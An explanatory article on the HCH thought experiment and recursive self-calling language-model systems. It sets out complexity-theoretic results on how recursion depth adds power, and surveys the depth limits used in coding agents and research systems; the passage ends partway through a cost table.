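# HCH's deep recursion and the shallow trees of practical self-calling systems

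## HCH, self-calling programs and how depth is counted

HCH is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In it, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies, without limit. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive too. Alignment researchers use HCH as an idealised picture of what a careful person could conclude with unlimited help, and as a target that some methods of training AI systems might approximate. Programmers have since built similar systems in which a language model splits up a large task and starts new model calls to work on the parts. The power claimed for HCH depends on very deep trees of consultations, whereas most of these programs stop after one or two levels. Both theory and measurement are needed to work out what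 more levels would add and whether present models could use them.

### The person and the copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, which first appeared in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a person named Hugh who owns a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, while granting that it had plenty of problems.

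Suppose the question is whether a family should buy a car or keep using buses and taxis. The top Hugh asks one copy what a car would cost per year and another what the family now spends on fares. The first copy asks three more copies about insurance, fuel and the car's loss in value. They answer 900, 1,100 and 1,500 dollars, so the first copy reports 3,500. The second copy asks one copy about buses and another about taxis, gets 1,300 and 1,200, and reports 2,500. The top Hugh compares the two totals and replies that the car makes sense only if the convenience is worth 1,000 dollars a year. The copy who looked up the insurance never learns that the car was being compared with buses and taxis.

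Each person in this tree is a node, with their own question and limited time. The node at the top is the root. Depth is the number of levels of calls below the root. The car tree has eight nodes and a depth of 2. The branching factor is the number of subquestions a node asks, here two or three. Aggregation is the step in which a parent combines its children's answers, which here takes only addition and a comparison.

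Readers of the post soon asked where the recursion ends. Richard Kennaway pointed out in the comments that if Hugh responds to a question by putting it to the machine, the simulated Hugh does the same and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that only some strategies fail this way, and that Hugh can answer easy questions himself and split the rest into smaller ones. A third commenter, cousin_it, noted that the definition only describes a fixed point, and that there may be many. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into passing on the same answer. Christiano agreed that choosing the person does not determine what HCH is if a chain of questions can go on forever.

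Finite versions avoid both problems. HCH₀ is the person alone, and HCHₙ is the person consulting HCHₙ₋₁. The car question needs HCH₂, in which the copies one level down have helpers and those helpers have none. Every chain in HCHₙ ends after n steps, and the full HCH is the limit of HCHₙ as n grows, if that limit exists. Rafael Harth, also in the comments, added that the person's working time must be set as well, and that each person's clock must stop while the copies below are working, because otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the root's hour.

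*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, instead limits the whole tree to at most n workers, each with 15 minutes. A parent gives each child part of its remaining budget, and the child reports how much it used. This limits the total work but doesn't fix the tree's shape, so 111 workers could form a bushy tree of depth 2 or a single chain of depth 110.

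### Weak and strong HCH

The HCH described so far is the weak version, in which each node receives a question and returns one answer. In strong HCH, nodes can hold longer exchanges and pass references to objects too large for any of them to read. Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, describes nodes that talk to each other directly and share an external memory, and notes that Christiano came to use "HCH" for the strong version while most other people meant the weak one.

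References let workers handle inputs that are too large to fit in a question. Ought gives the example of sorting a list with a million elements. If every question had to state its content in full, nobody could even tell the first worker what the list is. With a pointer, the worker receives a label that stands for the list, can open part of it, and can pass the label on unopened. Follow-up messages similarly use a label for a copy as it was after its last reply. Ought's design differs from Zhu's shared memory in that stored data can't be changed. If a node could change data that a distant node was using, it would become unclear what each worker was supposed to do.

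Nobody can run HCH itself, and the training method connected with it uses only a small tree at a time. Amplification makes a stronger answerer by letting a person or model consult several copies of a weaker one. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to a model M. Distillation then trains a model to give the amplified system's answers directly. Repeating the two steps gives iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried this on algorithmic problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and described it as building a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. After the first round, the model that the human consults already stands in for a small tree, though it need not reason like one internally. According to Zhu, the process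 most closely resembles HCH during amplification, when the copies divide up a task.

### The recursive language model

The recursive language model, or RLM, has had the most direct tests of depth of any self-calling program. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, designed it for inputs too long for a model to read at once. A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in, and the model's answers often get worse well before the window is full. An RLM keeps the long text outside the window and gives the model a programming session to work on it.

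Take a prompt that holds 50,000 customer messages and asks which month brought the most complaints about late delivery. A run could go like this:

1. The program opens a Python session and stores the entire prompt as a text variable. It also supplies a function that sends text to a model and returns the reply.
2. The root model receives a short description of the variable: its length, a few words from its beginning, and how to read parts of it. The messages themselves stay out of its context.
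3. The model writes code, perhaps to print twenty messages and find out how they look. The session runs the code and keeps any new variables. Only a shortened form of the printed text goes back to the model.
4. The model writes a loop that cuts the messages into batches of 100, sends each batch to a model call with an instruction to mark the relevant complaints, and stores the 500 replies in a list.
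5. Further code counts the marks by month and puts the result in a variable named Final. The program then stops and returns the contents of that variable.

Steps 3 and 4 can repeat many times. If the context window holds K tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each turn adds c of them, the root has at most K/c turns. However, the code in a single turn can launch any number of calls.

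Zhang and colleagues contrast this loop with a similar-looking common design in which the prompt goes straight into the model's context. The model writes out its final answer directly and must write a separate request for each sub-call. The context window therefore limits both input and output, and the model can delegate only as many tasks as it has room to write down. In an RLM, two lines of code can start a call for every line of the input, or for every pair of lines.

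The RLM combines features of strong and weak HCH. Its stored variable acts as a pointer, as in strong HCH, while each call is a single question with a single answer, as in weak HCH. The clock problem goes away because a model does nothing while its code waits for replies. Ordinary code can also do the aggregation without miscounting. But unlike in HCH, the nodes need not be copies of one another. In their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues used that model at the root and the smaller, weaker GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to HCH by using a single trained model at every node. Each node has its own Python session, from which it can start further copies.

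### Three ways of counting levels

Papers count depth differently. Zhang and colleagues set a maximum depth, counting from 0. At 0, the model has the variable and the code but can't make sub-calls. At 1, it can call plain models, which take and return text. At 2 or more, it can call another RLM, which has its own variable and code and can make further calls. Gandhi and colleagues also number the root 0, so their maximum depth of 2 allows three levels of agents.

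Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, count differently because they are proving theorems about what such systems can compute. In their model, a call pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only the subquestion. A return discards the child's working and adds its answer to the parent's text. The paused contexts form a stack, and formal depth is the greatest height the stack reaches, including the root, so a depth of 1 means no recursion. However, their introduction and review of earlier work use the other convention, in which "depth 1" describes systems with one level of sub-calls. The theorems would count those systems as depth 2.

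| Levels of calls below the root | Finite HCH | Zhang and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, formal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | HCH₀ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One | HCH₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two | HCH₂ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| n | HCHₙ | n | n | n + 1 |

From here on, depth means the number in the first column, whatever the source calls it.

Systems with the same depth number in the table can still differ. The bottom level of an RLM consists of plain model calls without code, whereas the bottom agents in Gandhi and colleagues' system have the same tools as the root. Depth 0 can also mean either a model that reads the prompt directly or an RLM that has code but makes no sub-calls. A depth-1 RLM differs from the bare model in having both code and sub-calls, so isolating what the sub-calls contribute requires comparing it with the depth-0 RLM.

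A run may also not reach the depth limit, the greatest depth that a system allows, because the model can choose not to make deeper calls. On one set of long transcripts, Gandhi and colleagues allowed depth 2, but nearly all the successful runs used depth 1.

### How fast a tree grows

If every node above the bottom level asks b subquestions, the root has b children, b² grandchildren, and so on down to bᵈ nodes at depth d. For b greater than 1, the whole tree contains

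1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1)

nodes. With b = 10 this comes to 11 nodes at depth 1, 111 at depth 2 and 1,111 at depth 3. Each extra level multiplies the number of calls by about ten, and roughly nine tenths of all the nodes sit at the bottom, where they answer without help. If the calls run one after another, at most d + 1 contexts are open at any moment, which is the stack height that Yang and colleagues count.

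A deeper tree is not always larger, however. A tree with two subquestions per node reaches depth 9 with 1,023 nodes, fewer than the ten-way tree needs to reach depth 3. An RLM that loops over 10,000 lines and makes one call for each has 10,001 nodes but a depth of only 1. A shallow program can therefore do a lot of work, but it lacks helpers who can divide their own questions further.

An exchange under the HCH post gives a sense of the scale its proponents have in mind. cousin_it asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers allowed, and added that most people were less optimistic. Ten levels make a tree of depth 9 with 1,111,111,111 nodes, or about three million years of working days. cousin_it objected that one day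 is not enough for any one person in the tree to become fluent in calculus.

The number of calls a task needs depends on how much of the input is relevant to the answer, and the two tests used in most of the depth experiments differ greatly in this respect. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, such as the single-needle task in *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a model has to find one phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text, so the relevant part stays the same size however long the text becomes. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the OOLONG benchmark, in which the model has to sort many short items into categories and then count or compare the results, which can require nearly every line of the input. One half of OOLONG uses synthetic collections of items, and the other uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, where the events are harder to separate.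 Zhang and colleagues added a harder variant, OOLONG-Pairs, whose questions concern pairs of items, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work.

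## What deep trees add in theory

Christiano and cousin_it could not settle what ten levels of people could achieve, partly because nobody can say exactly what a person can do in a day. Theorists avoid this problem by replacing the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that for a question n characters long, the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The theorists then ask which problems a tree of such algorithms can solve, and whether a deeper tree can solve more.

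*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this method for debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extended it to amplification and several other proposals.

### Three classes of problems

A complexity class groups problems by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input. Three classes matter most for HCH, and all of them contain only problems with yes-or-no answers:

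- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. One example is whether a railway map has a route between two stations.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Since a program can wipe its memory and use it again, it may run for exponentially many steps. Working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns belongs here.
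- EXPTIME, which Hubinger writes as EXP, contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. Such a program may also fill an exponential amount of memory.

For n = 50, n³ is 125,000, while 2ⁿ is about a million billion. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME. P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, and most theorists expect all three classes to differ.

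Hubinger assumes that the person, H, can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, that the trained model, M, can be arbitrarily powerful, and that H can consult M and get each answer in a single step. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which the best possible M always answers correctly. In amplification, the best possible M answers each question exactly as H would while consulting M, so M is HCH. The theorist chooses H's strategy to suit the problem, and the definition doesn't require H to be able to check M's answer.

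### Constant depth stays within P

Suppose every node must finish within n² steps. Writing a question takes at least one step, so a node can ask at most n² questions. A tree of depth 2 then has at most n⁴ nodes at the bottom, each doing up to n² steps of work, for a total of roughly n⁶ steps. With a limit of nᵏ steps per node and depth d, the total is roughly n to the power k(d + 1).

If d stays constant as n grows, that exponent is also constant, so a single program could do the work of the whole tree in polynomial time. This holds even if a child's time limit depends on the length of its own question, although the exponent then rises faster with d. A tree of constant depth therefore solves only problems in P, which H could already solve alone.

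The helpers can still be useful. With n = 1,000, one node in the example has a million steps and the depth-2 tree has about 10¹⁸, a trillion times as many. P covers both amounts because it allows any polynomial number of steps, whatever the exponent. Christiano's tree of ten levels also solves only problems in P if its depth and its number of questions per node stay fixed. Complexity classes describe how power grows with the size of the problem, so two systems in the same class can differ enormously at any particular size.

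### Polynomial depth reaches PSPACE

The tree can grow exponentially if its depth can increase with the length of the question. If a question of length n can lead to n levels of calls, even two subquestions per node give 2ⁿ nodes at the bottom, far more than any polynomial-time program could work through.

The memory needed stays small, though, because a program that simulates the tree can run the calls one after another, keeping only one path open at a time. It stores about n sets of notes, each of polynomial length if one polynomial limit covers the questions at every level. A tree of polynomial depth therefore can't solve anything outside PSPACE.

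It can also solve everything inside PSPACE. The standard way to show this uses quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements about variables that can be true or false, with "there is" or "for every" in front of each variable. Theorists can translate any PSPACE problem into such a formula with polynomially many variables. Here is one with three:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

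In words, is there a value of x such that, for every value of y, some value of z satisfies all three conditions? The last two conditions together force z to be the opposite of y.

An HCH tree can answer this by fixing one variable at each level. The root asks one child to suppose that x is false and another to suppose that x is true, and it says yes if either child does. Each child does the same with y but says yes only if both of its children do, because the formula has to hold for every y. The nodes at depth 2 fix z and, like the root, need only one yes. At depth 3 every variable has a value, so each node checks the three conditions.

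| x | y | Depth 3, z false | Depth 3, z true | Depth 2: does either z work? | Depth 1: do both values of y work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | no | no | no | no |
| false | true | yes | no | yes | no |
| true | false | no | yes | yes | yes |
| true | true | yes | no | yes | yes |

The child that assumed x is false reports no, because the conditions can't all be met when y is also false. The child that assumed x is true reports yes, so the root answers yes. The tree has 15 nodes, each of which only checks three short conditions or combines two answers.

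A formula with 100 variables needs only 100 levels, and each node's task is still easy. But the bottom level has 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, about 10³⁰. Even if each took a billionth of a second, running them one after another would take trillions of years.

### Why debate gets further with few levels

Irving and colleagues use the same kind of formula to show that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE. In the three-variable example, one debater chooses x, the opponent chooses y, and the first debater chooses z. The judge checks only the resulting line of the table. If both debaters play perfectly, the one arguing for yes wins exactly when the formula is true. Irving and colleagues describe debate as matching the definition of PSPACE based on games of polynomial length, and amplification as matching the definition based on recursion of polynomial depth.

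Their other main example is counting the primes among the first 2ⁿ numbers. One debater states the total count and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. They keep halving until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. An HCH tree can split the numbers in the same way, with each node adding its two children's counts. The debate needs only n halvings, but the HCH tree must reach all 2ⁿ numbers.

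This difference matters most when there are few levels. A debate with a single statement can solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, and each further statement adds power if the standard conjectures hold. But constant-depth amplification stays in P. The gap arises because the theory assumes a debater can find the best of exponentially many possible statements at once, while an HCH node has to ask about possibilities one by one.

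Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday destination. If the judge can compare any two places, a debate needs only two statements, because the opponent wins by naming somewhere better. An amplification tree that compares places in pairs works like a knockout tournament, so a million destinations require 20 rounds. Amplification could match debate if its subquestions came from a model trained to expose errors in the answers, instead of one that imitates a human questioner.

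### Unlimited depth reaches EXPTIME

The proofs for HCH without a depth limit imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A head moves along a tape divided into cells. At each step, a fixed rule uses the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head to determine what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In that proof, each node receives a Turing machine's state and whole tape, carries out one step, and passes the result to a single child. When the machine halts, its answer travels back up unchanged. The tree is a chain with one level for each of the machine's steps, and there can be exponentially many. Because every question has to include the whole tape, the method works only for machines that use polynomial memory.

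In a follow-up in July 2020, Hubinger raised the result for weak HCH from PSPACE to EXP. The new strategy never writes out the tape. It asks about one detail at one moment, with questions such as:

1. What state is the machine in after t steps?
2. Where is the head after t steps?
3. Which symbol is in cell c after t steps?

When t is 0, a node can answer from the original input. Otherwise it asks a few questions about step t − 1 and applies the machine's rule. Suppose a node has to find the symbol in cell 5 after 3 steps. It asks where the head was after 2 steps. If the head was at cell 4, nothing can have changed in cell 5, so the node asks which symbol was there after 2 steps and repeats the answer. If the head was at cell 5, the node asks for the machine's state and the old symbol, and looks up what the machine wrote. (Hubinger's own version numbers the cells from the head's position,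 but works in the same way.)

The root asks for the machine's state at a time so late that the machine must have halted. The question is still short, because even 2¹⁰⁰ has only 101 binary digits. A person with polynomial time can therefore take part in an exponentially long computation. No node sees the whole tape, and the tree recomputes each symbol whenever a node needs it.

The tree this requires is extremely large. In most of these calls, each level goes back at least one step, so the depth grows in proportion to the machine's running time. Yang and colleagues use nearly the same questions in their own proof. For a machine that runs T steps, their bound on the total number of calls is of the order of 4ᵀ, because different branches repeat the same questions. For T = 50, that is about 10³⁰ calls. If nodes could look up answers that other nodes had already found, a few thousand calls would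 be enough.

EXPTIME is also the upper bound for weak HCH, as long as every question has at most polynomial length. There are only exponentially many questions of that length, so a program can keep a table with a row for each one and go through it repeatedly, filling in an answer whenever the answers it depends on are already there. The program stops when a pass fills no new rows, so it finishes in exponential time. Yang and colleagues prove a general form of this bound that covers programs combining several models and tools.

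Strong HCH can exceed this limit because its questions may contain pointers. Hubinger stores the tape as a chain of linked cells and gives each node pointers to the parts on either side of the head. The node opens only the cells next to the head, carries out one step and passes new pointers to its child, so the question stays short however long the tape becomes. The chain from the PSPACE proof then works for any machine that always halts. Strong HCH therefore accesses R, the class of problems that some program can answer correctly in finite time on every input. The table argument no longer applies, because two questions with identical wording can point to different data.

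### Limiting the context instead of the time

The context window limits a language model more tightly than time does. Yang and colleagues therefore bound the length of the longest single context, which they call local space and write as S(n) for an input of length n. They count paused contexts separately because a program can keep those on disk until the model resumes them.

A model that never calls itself keeps everything it writes in its context, so a context of length S(n) allows about S(n) steps of reasoning. Their Theorem 2 shows that such a model can solve every problem solvable in time S(n), but none that needs more than roughly the square of that time. Models with contexts of polynomial length can therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

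A model with a constant number of levels can reuse space, and by Theorem 3 it can solve every problem in SPACE(S(n)), the class of problems that a program can solve with about S(n) cells of memory. By Theorem 5, it can solve nothing outside that class, because a constant number of contexts, each of length S(n), takes up only a constant multiple of S(n) in memory, and an ordinary program with that much memory can simulate them all. A model with a single context can do equally well if it periodically replaces its working with a short summary, so on this measure a few levels of recursion add nothing beyond what summaries provide.

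Deep recursion adds more because the paused contexts can together hold far more than any one of them. Theorem 1 shows that, with unlimited depth and an active context proportional to S(n), recursive models can solve every problem that takes time 2^(c·S(n)) for some constant c. With polynomial contexts, they can therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME. A model that kept all of that work in one context would need an exponentially longer one.

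The counting argument behind Theorem 5 also shows that depth has to grow faster than any polynomial to get beyond PSPACE. D paused contexts of length S fit into about D × S cells of memory, so if D and S are both polynomial, the total is too, and the system stays within PSPACE.

| Levels of calls below the root | HCH: polynomial time per node | Yang and colleagues: polynomial context, no limit on total steps |
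|---|---|---|
| None | P | P |
| Constant | P | PSPACE |
| Polynomial | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |

### How one level can reach PSPACE

In the second row of the table, the same constant depth gives P in one column and PSPACE in the other because the two models allow different total numbers of steps. An HCH node has polynomial time, so it can ask only polynomially many questions. Yang and colleagues set no such limit in these theorems. In the appendix that proves Theorem 1, they note that even a doubly exponential running time doesn't affect the result, because the definition restricts only local space and depth.

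Their proof for constant depth needs just one level below the root. The child simulates a Turing machine and records each step. When its context is nearly full, it summarizes the machine's current state and tape and returns the summary to the root, worded as the start of a new call. The root only completes the call, which starts a new child from the summary. The text of the call then disappears from the root's context, so the root can repeat this exponentially many times without filling it.

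This is another form of Hubinger's single-child chain, in which every parent waits for an answer that it will only pass on. If each node instead returns its result and ends, the waiting nodes are unnecessary, and a single level of calls, repeated exponentially many times, can replace exponentially many levels.

The trick works only if the root discards its past subquestions. If it kept the text of every one, as the parent does in Yang and colleagues' satisfiability experiment, its context would fill up. The root of an RLM can easily avoid this by writing a short loop that sends the current summary to a model, stores the reply in the same variable, and repeats until the task is done. The replies never have to enter the root's context, so a depth-1 RLM can in principle run the same process for as many calls as the budget allows.

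Yang and colleagues conclude that existing shallow systems, including the RLM, are no more powerful than a single context with summaries. This is true if local space includes everything the RLM's Python session stores, which is how their general definition treats a program's workspace. But it is misleading as a comparison of context windows, because the stored variable can be far larger than the model's context, and the code can run any ordinary program that fits in the session's memory without calling a model.

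### What the proofs require

The theorems assume that S(n) is at least n, so the whole input fits into the active context. They therefore don't help with inputs too long for the model to read, the problem for which Zhang and colleagues built the RLM. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion can't help until the relevant text has reached the context or the model has some other way to fetch it, and they give the needle-in-a-haystack test as an example. In their proofs, recursion reduces only the working memory needed on top of the input.

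The usual tests of long inputs don't need the extra power of deep trees either. Once a model has categorized each line of an OOLONG input, counting the lines in each category takes a few running totals. The work in OOLONG-Pairs grows quadratically, which is still polynomial. A loop at depth 1 can handle both tests. If a second level of calls improves the scores, the cause must be something that complexity classes leave out, such as the model judging short passages more reliably than long ones.

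The proofs also need trees far deeper than any working system could use. Imitating a machine for 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, would take on the order of a trillion levels, each with a paused context to store. An ordinary computer can carry out a trillion simple steps in minutes. Theorem 1 shows that small contexts are enough in principle, but it gives no reason to expect a tree to be an efficient way to do the work.

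Finally, every node must be right every time. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats judges as "limited but free of error", and Hubinger's definition considers only models that have reached the best possible result of their training. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can carry out each step exactly with some setting of its weights, but training might not find that setting. In the three-variable formula above, a single wrong answer at the bottom, for x true, y true and z false, would change the root's answer from yes to no.

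### The dispute over what the proofs mean

Commenters on Hubinger's post argued about whether such results are relevant to systems people could build. One critic assumed that no physical machine can solve problems outside P. HCH and similar proposals would solve such problems at their theoretical optimum, so on that assumption nobody can build a machine that behaves like the optimum. Because the existing safety arguments for these proposals are about the optimum, the critic concluded that they wouldn't establish the safety of any model someone actually trained.

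Another reader pointed out that the argument assumes P doesn't contain PSPACE. Hubinger's later result doesn't need this assumption for HCH, because P is known to be smaller than EXPTIME.

A commenter reviewing the post for the Alignment Newsletter objected that the critic had taken an analogy literally. In the proofs, P stands for whatever a person can do unaided. Read that way, the critic's premise is that no machine can solve problems that people can't, which is much less plausible. The reviewer also thought that polynomial time was a poor literal description of human ability, because complexity classes limit how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, while people are limited in how much work they can do at all. A person can solve a satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, even though the general problem is thought to lie outside P. But a person can't multiply a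 trillion numbers, which is in P.

The reviewer nevertheless saw some value in the results, and compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm would find the best policy if it had unlimited data and computing power. Such a proof doesn't describe any real training run, but an algorithm still deserves more trust for starting from one. The proofs about Turing machines impressed the reviewer less than the original proof about debate, because nobody expects people in an HCH tree to work by imitating a tape. The debate proof relies on narrowing a disagreement to one checkable point, which is also part of the reason for expecting debate to work.

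That distinction also applies within the results for HCH. The formula example resembles how a person might really use helpers, by splitting a question into cases and combining the answers, and it needs only one level per variable. The proofs for EXPTIME and R rely on questions about single cells at single moments, and on trees whose depth matches the machine's running time. They are therefore weaker evidence about what a deep tree of people or models would do with an ordinary question.

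Irving and colleagues had described their own complexity arguments as "analogies only". In the discussion, Hubinger similarly called the proofs something like analogies that help compare how powerful different proposals are in theory. Hubinger also accepted the gist of the critic's argument, that conclusions about the optimum needn't carry over to real models, but didn't think this counted against the proposals, only that they would need guarantees that also hold for models short of the optimum.

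## How deep current systems go and what each level costs

The complexity results do little to help developers choose a depth limit, because they treat depth 1 and depth 10 alike. Most makers of self-calling systems set the limit between 1 and 5, and some changed it during 2026. Several of these systems are coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, edits and tests software over many steps.

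### Limits in products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start subagents, which are model instances that each do part of the task in a fresh context and return a summary. At first, subagents couldn't start subagents of their own. JessYT reports in *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents* that a version released on June 10 allowed nesting up to five levels deep. By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed a lower default of three layers of subagents below the main conversation (depth 3). Users can change this limit, and setting it to 1 turns nesting off.

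Claude Code enforces its three-layer limit by withholding the tool that starts subagents from agents at the bottom, so they do their tasks alone, like the bottom nodes of a finite HCH. As a good use for nesting, Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds, which needs only depth 2. Anthropic doesn't explain there why it chose three layers, but cost is a likely reason.

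Claude Code also has dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a script that starts and coordinates many subagents. Ordinary subagents can't launch workflows, so the feature mainly widens the tree just below the main conversation.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began with a stricter limit, a depth fixed at 1. A code change, *Add configurable agent spawn depth*, made the depth a setting with a minimum of 1. The default was still 1 in the May 2026 version of the Codex documentation, *Subagents*, where OpenAI advised users to keep it unless they specifically needed recursive delegation. OpenAI warned that a higher limit could turn broad instructions to delegate into "repeated fan-out", which uses more tokens, takes longer and puts more load on the user's computer. For example, a child agent told to "give each part to a separate agent" may split its own part in the same way if it can start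 agents itself, and so may its children.

By early September, the documented Codex settings no longer included a depth limit, only a cap on how many agents can be open at once. Codex may still limit depth internally.

OpenAI's service for software developers is more permissive. Its multi-agent mode, still in beta in November 2026, has no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents. But by default only three subagents can be active at once across the whole tree, and OpenAI recommends that number for most work. Agents can message each other and assign follow-up tasks, so they can hold longer exchanges, as in strong HCH.

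OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, has a depth limit that users can change, and agents at the limit can't start subagents. By default, it also allows each agent at most five active children, to prevent what its developers call "runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator". That cap applies to each agent separately, so a full tree of depth 5 could still contain 3,905 subagents. A separate setting limits how many of an agent's children can run at the same time.

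A cap on open agents can also limit depth, because a parent has to stay open while it waits for a child. Under the six-agent default that Codex had in May, a single chain could hardly have gone deeper than six levels, even without a depth limit.

### Limits in research systems

Several research systems allow only one level of delegation. In Context-Folding, a model opens a branch for a subtask and later replaces the branch's intermediate work with its result. *Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a single-level workflow. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can direct up to 100 subagents, all directly below one orchestrator. AsyncThink has one organizer that hands subquestions to workers and collects their answers. The RLM's default depth is also 1.

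Other systems allow more levels of recursion. ADaPT splits a task only after the model has failed to do it directly, then treats each subtask the same way, up to a set depth. In THREAD, a running model can start child threads with contexts derived from its own, and those can start further threads. The ReDel toolkit lets agents decide when to delegate and lets developers inspect the resulting tree afterwards.

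*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) uses a whole coding agent at each level of recursion. Each subagent has the same capabilities as its parent, including the ability to start more subagents, and the default depth limit is 3.

| System | Default depth limit | Highest limit | Depth reported in use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | 3 | User can change it; no maximum stated | Not reported | Anthropic |
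| Codex, May 2026 | 1 | User can change it; no maximum stated | Not reported | OpenAI |
| Codex, September 2026 | No depth setting listed | No depth setting listed | Not reported | OpenAI |
| OpenAI multi-agent mode, November 2026 | None | None | Not reported | OpenAI |
| Recursive Agent Harness | 3 | User can change it | Not reported | Lumer and Paul |
| Context-Folding | 1 | 1 | 1 | Xiang and colleagues |
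| RLM | 1 | User can change it | Varies by experiment | Zhang and colleagues |

The fourth column matters most for HCH, because runs can stop short of the limit, and it is nearly empty.

### Recursive Agent Harnesses

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, files and instructions and runs its working loop. In an RLM of depth 1, the calls below the root go to a model without a harness. Lumer and Paul asked what would change if each call went to a model with a full harness, which could read and write files, run programs, search the web and plan its work.

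Their parent agent first inspects the document to see how much work there is. If there are five entries or fewer, it starts subagents one by one through ordinary tool calls. If there are more, it writes a script that starts them all in parallel. Each subagent works in a separate workspace and writes its result to a shared file, and the script combines the results.

Lumer and Paul tested this on 199 questions from the synthetic half of OOLONG, with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. They took the scores for the other methods from an earlier paper:

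| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in the context | GPT-5 | 59.22% |
| RLM | GPT-5 | 64.38% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 71.75% |
| Recursive Agent Harness | GPT-5 | 81.36% |
| Recursive Agent Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.77% |

With GPT-5 as the model for both, the harness scored 9.61 points higher than Codex. The 95% confidence interval is 4.2 to 14.8 points, but it treats the Codex score as exact because Lumer and Paul didn't have Codex's results for individual questions. Switching the harness to Claude Sonnet 4.5 added another 8.41 points, almost as much as the change of harness.

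The gain can't be attributed to depth, because Lumer and Paul didn't compare depth limits or report how many levels any run reached. The task seems to need only one level. In their main example, a document has 1,772 entries and the parent starts one subagent for each, which makes a tree of depth 1 with 1,773 nodes. In their printed instructions, they ask subagents for a concise answer and don't mention starting further agents, so most runs may well have stopped at depth 1.

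A simpler explanation is that a model judged the entries. According to Lumer and Paul, the Codex baseline relied on pattern matching in code, which is a poor way to decide what a sentence is about. They attribute the RLM's lower score to a lack of files, code and outside services, although the RLM that Zhang and colleagues designed does run code. The systems compared therefore differ in several ways, including their tools, their instructions and the number of model judgments.

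Their account of the runs is also inconsistent. They write in the main results that every run produced a script for starting subagents, but their discussion of failures describes a few runs in which the parent answered without one. Those runs would have had a depth of 0.

### Wide teams and deep teams

The large agent teams of 2026 look mostly wide, as far as public accounts show. Kimi K2.5's 100 subagents form a single layer by design. Lumer and Paul describe thousands of subagents running in parallel, but their worked example also has a single layer. Public descriptions of dynamic workflows likewise focus on how many subagents a script can start.

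For many other teams, the shape of the tree is unknown. Claude Code and OpenAI's multi-agent mode both permit several levels, but their documentation doesn't give the depth real runs reach. The number of agents doesn't determine the depth either, since 1,110 subagents could all be one level below the root or form a ten-way tree of depth 3.

The makers' advice favors wide trees over deep ones. OpenAI recommends its multi-agent mode for work that splits into independent parts, such as reviewing a program separately for correctness, security and missing tests. It recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before. If the root agent can identify all the independent parts at the start, it can assign them itself. A second level helps when an agent has to start work on a part before it can tell that the part is divisible. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, can't assign verifiers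 until it has found problems.

### Time and money

Suppose every node above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, and each call costs two cents and takes 20 seconds, not counting time spent waiting for its children. If the calls run one after another, the tree takes 20 seconds times the number of nodes. If all the nodes at each level can run in parallel, a tree of depth d takes 20 × (d + 1) seconds.

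| Depth | Calls | One after another | Fully parallel | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | $0.02 |
| 1 | 11 | 220 seconds | 40 seconds | $0.22 |
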